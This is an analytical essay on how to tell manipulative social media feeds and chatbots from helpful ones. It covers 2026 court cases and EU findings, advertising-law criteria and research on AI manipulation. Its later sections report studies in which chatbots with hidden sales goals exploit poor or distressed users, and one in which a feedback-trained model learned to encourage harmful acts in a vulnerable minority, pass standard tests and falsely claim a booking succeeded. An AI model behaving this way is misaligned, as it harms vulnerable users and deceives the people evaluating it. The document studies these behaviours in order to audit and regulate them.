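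In June the judge rejected the companies' requests to overturn the verdict, as MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) reported, and denied them a new trial. Meta appealed in July and YouTube followed within days, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026).

A second Los Angeles jury was due to hear a case that two other young people had brought against Meta and Snap, the maker of Snapchat. CBS News' *Jury selection begins in Meta and Snap trial over social media addiction claims* lists endless scrolling among the features the plaintiffs complained about. Kitson's (2026) *Snap settles US social media trial days after Meta* reports that Meta settled first and Snap settled two days before opening statements.

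The first jury decided that the companies' designs had harmed one person. The verdict is useful to other plaintiffs, but companies can't tell from it which features of a feed are wrong, or whether the same feed would be acceptable for somebody less vulnerable.

The state of New Mexico sued Meta. Huamani and Schuettler (2026), in *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*, report that in the first phase of the trial, in March, a jury ordered $375 million in penalties. It found that Meta had damaged children's mental health knowingly, and had hidden what it knew about the sexual exploitation of children on its services. In the second phase, in August, Judge Bryan Biedscheid added $567 million. He compared the platforms to factories, and the psychological harm to children to the pollution that factories produce.

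Like factory smoke, the harm from a recommender system can be unintended. Meta need not intend its system to find sad clips for a 13-year-old. But smoke also harms people who have nothing to do with the factory, whereas these children use Meta's product, and what each child sees depends partly on what that child does. The same feed may help one child and harm another. Treating the harm as pollution gives a judge a reason to reduce it, but no way to distinguish a manipulative feed from one that is simply bad for people.

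Biedscheid's order included warnings on the platforms and a limit of 90 hours a month for users under 18. It applies only in New Mexico and has no deadline. Meta said it would appeal.

### Two hours a day

Meta reached a much larger settlement later in August, days into a California trial in a case brought by four states. Keller (2026), in *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions*, counts 51 attorneys general who signed it. Meta will pay their states and territories at least $12 billion, and $5 billion more if they persuade its competitors to make similar commitments. Meta admitted no wrongdoing, according to Bansal and Hendrix (2026) in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*.

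According to ABC7 New York's *Meta settles with states in landmark social media addiction trial* (2026), the settlement restricts teenagers' late-night access and sets a default limit of two hours a day for users under 18. That limit is stricter than the New Mexico order's 90 hours a month, which is about three hours a day.

Time limits should help with lost sleep, but they do much less about what a feed shows. In Amnesty's tests, an account could reach videos about suicidal thoughts in less than an hour, when more than half of the daily allowance would still remain.

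TikTok settled with Alabama a month after Meta's agreement. It will pay $116.2 million at first and another $183.8 million if enough other attorneys general settle too. Keller considers TikTok's product design commitments fairly weak compared with Meta's.

Keller objects to both settlements mainly because they let governments get around the First Amendment. States can obtain by agreement restrictions that courts would strike down as laws, and users whose access to information changes have no real opportunity to object. Settlements are also a poor source for a definition of manipulation, since a company may accept a restriction simply because it costs less than a trial.

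### "Autopilot mode"

The European Commission has come closer to saying what is wrong with the way a feed works. In February 2026 it issued a preliminary finding that TikTok's addictive design broke the Digital Services Act, an EU law that requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk Under the DSA* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) explains the Commission's view that endless scrolling "rewards" users with new content and can push them into "autopilot mode".

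This resembles a process account of unfair influence, because people on autopilot are no longer deciding whether to watch the next video. It also applies to people who fully understand the app. The Commission was also concerned about harm, especially to children. *EU finds TikTok violates its digital rule book* (McNeil, 2026) cites Commission figures showing that 7 percent of children aged 12 to 15 spend four to five hours a day on TikTok.

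In November the Commission issued another preliminary finding, about which videos the feed selects. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, the more a user interacts with one kind of content, the more of it the feed recommends. The Commission thinks this can harm vulnerable adults and minors when the content concerns sadness, isolation or body image.

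A platform breaks this law if it fails to assess and reduce a risk. The Commission doesn't have to prove TikTok's intent or show that a particular child fell ill. This suits a system whose makers may not know what it has learned to show. But Dittmer points out that the law relies on platforms' own reports about their risks and leaves regulators to prove a breach without clear enough standards. Dittmer proposes that regulators set binding design standards and require companies to prove they meet them.

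TikTok disputes both findings. It called the first "categorically false and entirely meritless" and said the second distorted how its platform works. Neither finding is final. If the Commission confirms a breach, it can fine TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, up to 6 percent of its worldwide turnover. ByteDance reportedly hoped for revenue of as much as $186 billion in 2025, and 6 percent of that would be about $11 billion.

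### The companies' defences

TikTok says it gives users "direct and intuitive control" over what they see. Users do shape their feeds, both by what they watch and by the buttons they press. But they may not want the kind of control that comes from a system learning from every pause. The girl with the guitar never asked for sad clips, but the app showed them to her in response to her behavior. TikTok could better defend her feed as her own choice if the app also let her say what she wanted and then acted on it.

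Personalization clearly helps some users. It can help a child who is the only person in town interested in beetles find others who like them, whereas a chronological feed might bury beetle videos under unrelated posts. Users also slightly preferred Twitter's engagement feed overall, which supports the companies' case. Any rule against personalization would therefore take something useful away from some users, including children with unusual interests.

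The evidence of harm is mixed, as the companies say. In 2023 a committee of the US National Academies reviewed the research and found that it did not support the conclusion that social media changes adolescents' health at the population level. Some children could still be seriously harmed, because an average can hide a small group who suffer and another who benefit. But the mixed evidence makes harm hard to establish under any law that requires proof of causation.

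The companies also argue that curating a feed is protected speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that platforms engage in expression when they select and arrange other people's posts according to their own content standards. But the majority said it was not addressing feeds that respond only to how users behave online. A feed that ranks videos only by predicted viewing time might be one of these, but a feed that also removes or demotes posts under the company's rules is harder to classify.

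This defence is hard to reconcile with the first. If a feed simply gives users what they choose, it is unclear what the company is expressing through it. And if the feed does express the company's own judgment, the company is more responsible for what it shows a 13-year-old.

State legislators have tried to define the problem by how the feed works. New York and California both passed laws in 2024 that require companies to get a parent's consent before showing a minor an "addictive feed", which broadly means a feed that selects items using information about the user. The laws generally allow videos from accounts the minor follows. The companies' trade group challenged California's law on free speech grounds, but in September 2025 a federal appeals court declined to block most of it.

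These laws don't require anybody to show that a child misunderstood a message or came to harm. A regulator only needs to know what information the system used. But the laws treat a feed that finds beetle videos for a lonely child much the same as one that finds the child sad clips. They also allow feeds based on children's explicit choices, which are not always safe. A girl with an eating disorder may follow a dozen accounts about losing weight, and a feed limited to the accounts she follows would still show her their posts.

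## Applying the advertising criteria to AI behaviour

The advertising cases provide eight criteria for telling a manipulative feed or chatbot from a helpful one. Regulators and psychologists developed them mostly for messages written by people, so each criterion needs a new measurement method when software produces the behavior.

| Criterion | What an authority must show | How to measure it in an AI system | Where it fails |
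|---|---|---|---|
| Separation | The audience can't tell, at the time, that someone is selling to it | Ask users which parts of an answer or feed somebody paid for | The advice and the advertisement may be the same sentence, or nothing may be for sale |
| Trusted figure | The seller uses trust unrelated to the product, or an independence it doesn't have | Compare the same recommendation from a friendly character and from a plain text box | It says nothing about feeds, which have no figure to trust |
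| Recognition | The audience doesn't know that the message is trying to influence it | Ask users what a message is for and who gains from it | Many harmless influences go unnoticed |
| Use | The audience can't act on what it knows | Ask users what they intend to do, then compare what they do with and without the feature | Most adults fail sometimes, so somebody has to decide how much is too much |
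| Direct appeal | The message tells a child to buy, or to get an adult to buy | Search replies for such instructions | Hints and pleas escape |
| Worse bargain | People who can't judge an offer get less than they would have elsewhere | Compare the system's advice with and without a commercial goal | A trick can sell a fairly priced product |
| Avoidability | Neither child nor parent could reasonably have prevented a substantial loss | Try to leave, or press "Not interested", and count how often it works | Small losses don't count |
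| Audience | The selling is directed at people under a set age | Estimate users' ages and record what each age group sees | It forbids harmless selling to 12-year-olds and permits cruel selling to 13-year-olds |

The worse-bargain criterion is easier to apply to a chatbot than it was to prize candy, because researchers can test what a chatbot recommends when it has no instructions to sell. Nobody could find out what a candy shop would have recommended without prize packages to sell. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a chatbot with an invented airline customer who was very short of money and had to choose between a $420 refund and a $150 voucher. Without instructions to sell, the model recommended the refund all 20 times. When it had hidden instructions from the airline to promote the voucher, it gave the customer's lack of money as a reason to take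 the voucher.

### Incentives, intent, covertness and harm

AI researchers have mostly defined manipulation by looking at the system rather than its audience. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) reviews earlier definitions and finds that they depend on four axes.

A system has an incentive to change people if doing so would raise the reward it receives in training. Researchers can check for this incentive by drawing a causal diagram. For example, a video recommender rewarded for viewing time has an incentive to affect moods if one arrow runs from its choice of video to the viewer's mood, and another from mood to the next day's viewing time. It may never act on that incentive, perhaps because it has too little data to learn that gloomy viewers watch more.

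**Intent.** A system intends an effect if it does something like planning how the effect will serve its objective, which doesn't require a mind. One possible test is to change the circumstances and see whether the system adapts. A companion chatbot that switches to teasers when its pleas stop working on a user looks like it is planning, while one that keeps pleading may just be imitating its training text.

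**Covertness** is the degree to which people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them. Asking people whether they are aware is unreliable, because they may misunderstand the system or say yes because the question suggests it.

**Harm.** People are harmed if they would have been better off without the system's action. For a video feed, it is hard to say what "without" means, because the alternative could be random videos, the newest videos, a competitor's app or no app at all.

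The advertising rules contribute covertness and harm to a definition of manipulation. Their separation and recognition criteria are more precise than covertness in general because they specify what the audience has to know. *Keppel* also suggests a basis for comparison, which is what people would have got from a seller who did not use the method.

The rules give much less guidance on incentives and intent, because regulators hardly needed to examine either. A cereal company obviously gains when children want its cereal, and the FTC doesn't have to prove what a seller intended. An AI system's incentives can be less obvious, because they depend on what its training rewarded as well as on what the company behind it sells.

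The four axes lack a description of the person being influenced, which every children's rule contains in some form. They also don't accommodate the use criterion. Carroll and colleagues, like Susser and colleagues, count any influence that people know about as either persuasion or coercion. Neither description fits a teenager who knows that the next video will start by itself, wants to go to bed and watches it anyway.

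### Harm in the process

El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, define manipulation by how it works. Under their definition, a chatbot's output is manipulative if it meets three conditions:

- it is likely to shape, reinforce or change what users believe, prefer or do;
- it does this by exploiting mental shortcuts and biases, or by misrepresenting information;
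- it is likely to damage users' ability to make their own decisions.

Some researchers call the damage done by manipulation a process harm, and it exists even if the user ends up no worse off. Honest persuasion can also have a harmful outcome. For example, good evidence that a meal is nutritious might persuade someone to give it to a child who is allergic to one of its ingredients.

This is close to a process account of unfair influence, except that it counts the flawed process as a harm in itself. El-Sayed and colleagues allow that other moral considerations can outweigh that harm, which may excuse the parent who arranges peas into a smile. They also admit that manipulation and rational persuasion are hard to separate in practice. For example, a fitness coach may cite sound research on exercise and shame a client about their body in the same session.

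Developers have a practical reason to look at the process, because they can read a model's replies before release but can't observe their effect on the public. However, manipulative replies are poor predictors of that effect. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Some participants discussed a public policy, an investment or a food supplement with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal. Others read cards that favored one side.

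The researchers told one version of the model to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to guilt or false urgency. In the policy conversations, 30.3 percent of its replies contained at least one of eight such tactics, compared with 8.8 percent for a version that had only the hidden goal. But the two versions did not differ significantly in how often people in these conversations changed their beliefs or acted on them. Appeals to guilt and fear were associated with less belief change, though this doesn't prove that guilt backfires, since the model may have tried it mostly on people who were already resisting.

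Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, found a similar gap. In their experiment, 1,035 people asked a chatbot for everyday advice, and in some conditions it had a hidden aim, such as making a lonely user more dependent on it. The researchers ran existing manipulation detectors on the conversations and found that the scores had almost no relation to how far people's beliefs moved. The only measure that did better was a rating of overall persuasiveness, and its correlation with belief change was just 0.14.

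### What raters agree to call manipulation

A definition is little use to a regulator if people can't agree on when it applies. Raters for *MentalManip* (2024) read dialogues between people in films, and raters for *SELF-PERCEPT* (2025) read dialogues between people on reality television. Raters for *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) looked for influence in conversations between AI agents, while the other two studies in the table used chatbot replies. The studies measured agreement with slightly different statistics, but on all of them 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

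| Study | What the raters decided | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| *MentalManip* | Whether a dialogue contained manipulation | 0.60 |
| *SELF-PERCEPT* | Whether a dialogue contained manipulation | 0.43 |
| *Inter-Agent Influence* | Which kinds of influence a conversation contained | 0.27 |
| Akbulut and colleagues | Whether a difficult reply contained a given tactic | −0.05 (experts and laypeople) |
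| Jiang and colleagues | Whether a reply steered the customer to the company's option | 0.90 |
| Jiang and colleagues | Whether a reply used the customer's situation as a lever | 0.69 |

The score below zero comes from a small set of borderline replies. On clear examples, an AI judge matched the experts' labels about 95 percent of the time. But companies are most likely to dispute the borderline cases, where the experts and laypeople agreed no more than chance would predict.

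Jiang and colleagues' raters probably did better because their questions were narrower. A rater doesn't need a theory of autonomy to decide whether a reply uses a customer's poverty as a reason to take a voucher.

Benchmarks that rank models share this uncertainty. *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) scored 13 models on 15 manipulative strategies across 1,000 scenarios, with another model playing the user. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored significantly higher than the rest. GPT-5.4 was about as capable as these four but did not score as high, so a capable model need not be manipulative. The scores came from an AI judge that also read each model's private reasoning, which an outside regulator might not be able to see. They also combine flattery, obfuscation and emotional blackmail, so two models with the same total could pose very different risks to a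 child.

### Models that learn whom to manipulate

A model can behave well on average and still treat a few people badly. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small Meta model on simulated users' approval, much as a company might train one on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot they were tempted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. Most approved of sound advice, but a "gameable" minority approved of replies that encouraged the harmful behaviour.

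The model learned to encourage the gameable users while still giving everyone else sound advice, even when only 2 percent of users were gameable. Nobody had instructed it to look for these users, but it identified them from clues in the information it had about each user, such as signs of depending too much on the chatbot. It scored about the same on standard tests for flattery and toxic language as it had before the training.

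The researchers' remedies worked only partly. Adding safety training did little to stop the harmful advice but improved scores on the standard tests, which could give a developer false confidence. In another setting, a chatbot learned to tell users it had booked a ticket when the booking had failed. When the researchers used a second model to remove such conversations from the training data, the chatbot learned to talk users out of the trip instead.

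The researchers designed the simulated users' weaknesses, so the experiment can't show how often this happens in commercial products. But it does change the mixed-audience problem that defeated the FTC's ban, because this model could find a susceptible 2 percent of users and treat them differently.

Jiang and colleagues tested existing models for targeting. They wrote pairs of customer messages that differed by one sentence. For example, one message said "Money is extremely tight for me right now" and the other said that money was not an issue. Each of 15 models answered both messages, with and without instructions to promote the option it had not recommended on its own. Two AI judges recorded whether each reply used the differing sentence to pressure the customer.

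Twelve of the models targeted customers who were in distress or short of money. In the nine open-source models, instructions to sell increased exploitation by 10.4 percentage points more for customers who were short of money than for those who weren't, and by 6.7 points more for customers in distress than for those who weren't. But GPT-6.1 Sol almost never promoted the company's option, and GPT-5.4 mini exploited customers who were short of money less than the others. A company can therefore build an assistant that doesn't exploit customers in these situations.

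The open-source models exploited customers who said they didn't understand the subject 3.4 points less than those who said they did. This makes the results harder to apply to children, because ignorance is a large part of what makes children vulnerable. The difference could arise because the models can flatter customers on the knowledge they claim to have.

### Does the behavior rise with vulnerability?

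An auditor could use the same method to test for exploitation more generally. The auditor would change one sign of vulnerability, keep everything else the same, and check whether a behavior that benefits the company becomes more common.

Suppose a company tunes a companion chatbot to prolong conversations. An auditor writes 1,000 pairs of goodbye messages. In each pair, one user has mentioned getting very upset when people are cross, and the other has said that this doesn't bother them. The auditor sends every message to the versions of the chatbot from before and after the tuning, and counts the replies that press the user to stay.

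| Version | User gets upset | User doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 4% | 3% |
| After tuning | 24% | 9% |
| Increase | 20 points | 6 points |

The tuning made the chatbot pushier with all users, but the increase was 14 points larger with users who get upset. The margin of error is about 4 points either way, so chance is a very unlikely explanation.

An average across all users would hide this difference. If 2 percent of the app's users had mentioned getting upset, the new version would press 9.3 percent of all users to stay (0.02 × 24 + 0.98 × 9), barely more than the 9 percent it would press if it treated the upset users like everyone else.

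However, a system with a low score can still be manipulative. If the tuning had raised the rate to 24 percent for both groups, the test would show no targeting, although the app would have become much worse. The Santa commercials would also have passed, because every viewer saw the same ones. They presumably worked far better on small children than on adults, so an auditor should also check whether a behavior's effect rises with vulnerability. This check requires human participants. Researchers can't ethically set out to harm children, but they could measure a small effect, such as a few extra minutes of conversation.

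The test can also flag kindness, since a good chatbot comforts an anxious child more than a calm one. Behavior that increases with the user's vulnerability is a bad sign only if it serves somebody else at the user's expense.

### Five behaviors under every criterion

Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *The Siren Song of LLMs*, sort manipulative chatbot designs into those that shape beliefs, prolong use or steer decisions. Advertising rules were written mainly for the last group, so a fair trial of the criteria should include behaviors that sell nothing. Consider these five:

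- a companion app makes a 10-year-old feel guilty for saying goodnight;
- a reading tutor, for which a school pays a fixed price, praises an 8-year-old for starting another chapter;
- a chatbot recommends a guitar to a 12-year-old without revealing that the maker paid for the tip;
- a video app plays one clip after another to a 13-year-old at midnight;
- a chatbot urges an unhappy 15-year-old to talk to a parent.

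Most people would object to the guilt trip and the hidden payment, many to the autoplay, and hardly anyone to the praise or the advice to talk to a parent. In the table, "selling" includes any request that serves a company's commercial interest.

| Criterion | Guilt trip | Tutor's praise | Hidden payment | Autoplay | Talk to a parent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separation | Fails | Passes | Fails | Passes | Passes |
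| Trusted figure | Fails | Passes | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Recognition | Unclear | Fails | Fails | Unclear | Passes |
| Use | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Direct appeal | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Worse bargain | Fails | Passes | Unclear | Fails if it costs sleep | Passes |
| Avoidability | Passes | Passes | Unclear | Unclear | Passes |
| Audience (under 13) | Fails | Passes | Fails | Passes | Passes |
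| Manipulative output (El-Sayed and colleagues) | Fails | Unclear | Fails | Not covered | Passes |

The recognition and use criteria wrongly classify the tutor as manipulative. An 8-year-old probably doesn't realize that praise is meant to keep children reading, and may find it hard to resist.

The direct-appeal criterion doesn't cover any of the three objectionable behaviors, because none of them involves telling a child to buy something. A regulator could extend it to any instruction to a child. It would then cover "Please don't leave", but also "Please talk to your mother", which may be helpful advice.

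Autoplay passes the separation and trusted-figure criteria because it contains no sales message. The hidden payment may pass the worse-bargain criterion if the guitar is as good as any other at its price, even though the chatbot misled the child.

A combination does better than any of these alone. An AI system manipulates a person if:

- it steers the person towards something that serves an aim other than the person's own interests, such as a sale, a longer session or a better rating;
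- the steering works because the person can't recognize it, or can't act on that recognition;
- the person ends up worse off than if the system had not had that aim, or runs a real risk of this.

The first condition uses what Carroll and colleagues call incentives. An investigator can look for the aim in a system's instructions, its training and the company's business, and doesn't have to prove that anyone intended to manipulate. The second condition combines the recognition and use criteria, and the exploitation test can provide evidence for it. The third is the worse bargain from *Keppel*, widened to include risks and losses other than money.

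The guilt trip meets all three conditions. Autoplay does too if it keeps the 13-year-old up later than they intended. The hidden payment counts because a child who follows paid advice risks getting a worse guitar, even if this guitar turns out to be a good one. The praise and the advice to talk to a parent serve the child, so they don't meet the first condition.

This account is inclusive, but it leaves out some influence that philosophers call manipulation, such as that of the friends who secretly kept the martini drinker sober. It also depends on a judgment about what is good for people. If the tutor's maker earned money for every chapter, the praise would meet the first condition, and whether it counted as manipulation would depend on whether the extra reading was good for the child.

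### How well software can estimate age

Estimating each user's age would solve the mixed-audience problem only if the estimates were reliable, and at present they aren't. According to *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (2026), estimates from faces tend to be least accurate for teenagers and young adults, and in the worst cases the software may estimate that a 17-year-old is over 20 or only 13. *Artificial Intelligence as a Tool for Combating Child Labour* (2026) reports an average error of 5.3 years on a set of African faces, and 4.6 years for the children among them. The best model in *Dorsal Hand Images for Immersive (XR) and Privacy-preserving Age Assurance* (2026), which uses photographs of the back of the hand, was wrong by 5.8 years on average. These are research systems, and commercial ones may do better.

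Errors near the cutoff matter more than the average error. Suppose the hand model estimates a user's age as 21, and the true age is spread around that estimate with a standard deviation of 7.5 years, roughly what the model's test results imply. The chance that the user is under 18 is then about 34 percent. For the company to be 95 percent sure that the user is an adult, the estimate would have to be about 30. A strict gate would block many people in their twenties, while a loose one would admit many 15-year-olds.

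A company can reduce both errors by relying on the software only in clear cases. *Facial Age Estimation for Age Fraud Detection in National ID Systems* (2026) describes a system that sends people near the cutoff for a document check. This works better for a cutoff of 18 than for one of seven or eight, when children begin to understand persuasive intent, because few young children have a document to show a chatbot.

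Software could also look directly for signs that a user is vulnerable, as Williams and colleagues' model learned to do. A company could use those signs to protect people, but it would be collecting the same information it needs to exploit them.

A rule can forbid the worst behaviours, such as guilt trips and hidden payments, without anyone knowing the user's age, because adults gain nothing from them. Age estimation is useful mainly for things that adults may reasonably want, such as labelled advertisements and endless feeds.

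### Adults who are vulnerable for a while

Adults can also be vulnerable, if that means being less able than the average adult to recognize or resist a given influence. In *When LLMs Manipulate*, Asif, Rosales Laguan and colleagues (2026) showed manipulative and neutral chatbot replies to 120 people. They concluded that vulnerability depends on wording and context and is not necessarily a fixed trait. Their statistics need caution because they report two correlations, 0.71 and 0.90, for what appears to be the same relationship. But their conclusion fits Jiang and colleagues' finding that one sentence about money changed how models treated an otherwise identical customer.

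The law usually protects vulnerable people by group, such as children or the terminally ill. Carroll and colleagues cite a legal scholar who argues that the usual tests based on a reasonable person no longer work when software can target one individual at a particular time of day. No law lists tired nurses as a vulnerable group, but a nurse who shops carefully at noon may be less careful at three in the morning after a double shift.

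If anyone can be vulnerable, though, a rule that kept sellers away from vulnerable people would stop nearly all selling. Such a rule may make sense for young children, who can never evaluate advertising. For adults, it would be better to forbid sellers from using the vulnerability to pressure them. An undertaker could then sell a widow a coffin, but could not tell her that buying a cheaper one would show how little she loved her husband. Jiang and colleagues' instructions to their judges draw this line fairly well. A chatbot may sympathize with customers in trouble and explain what things cost, but it may not use the trouble as a reason to buy, to decide immediately or to stop asking other people.
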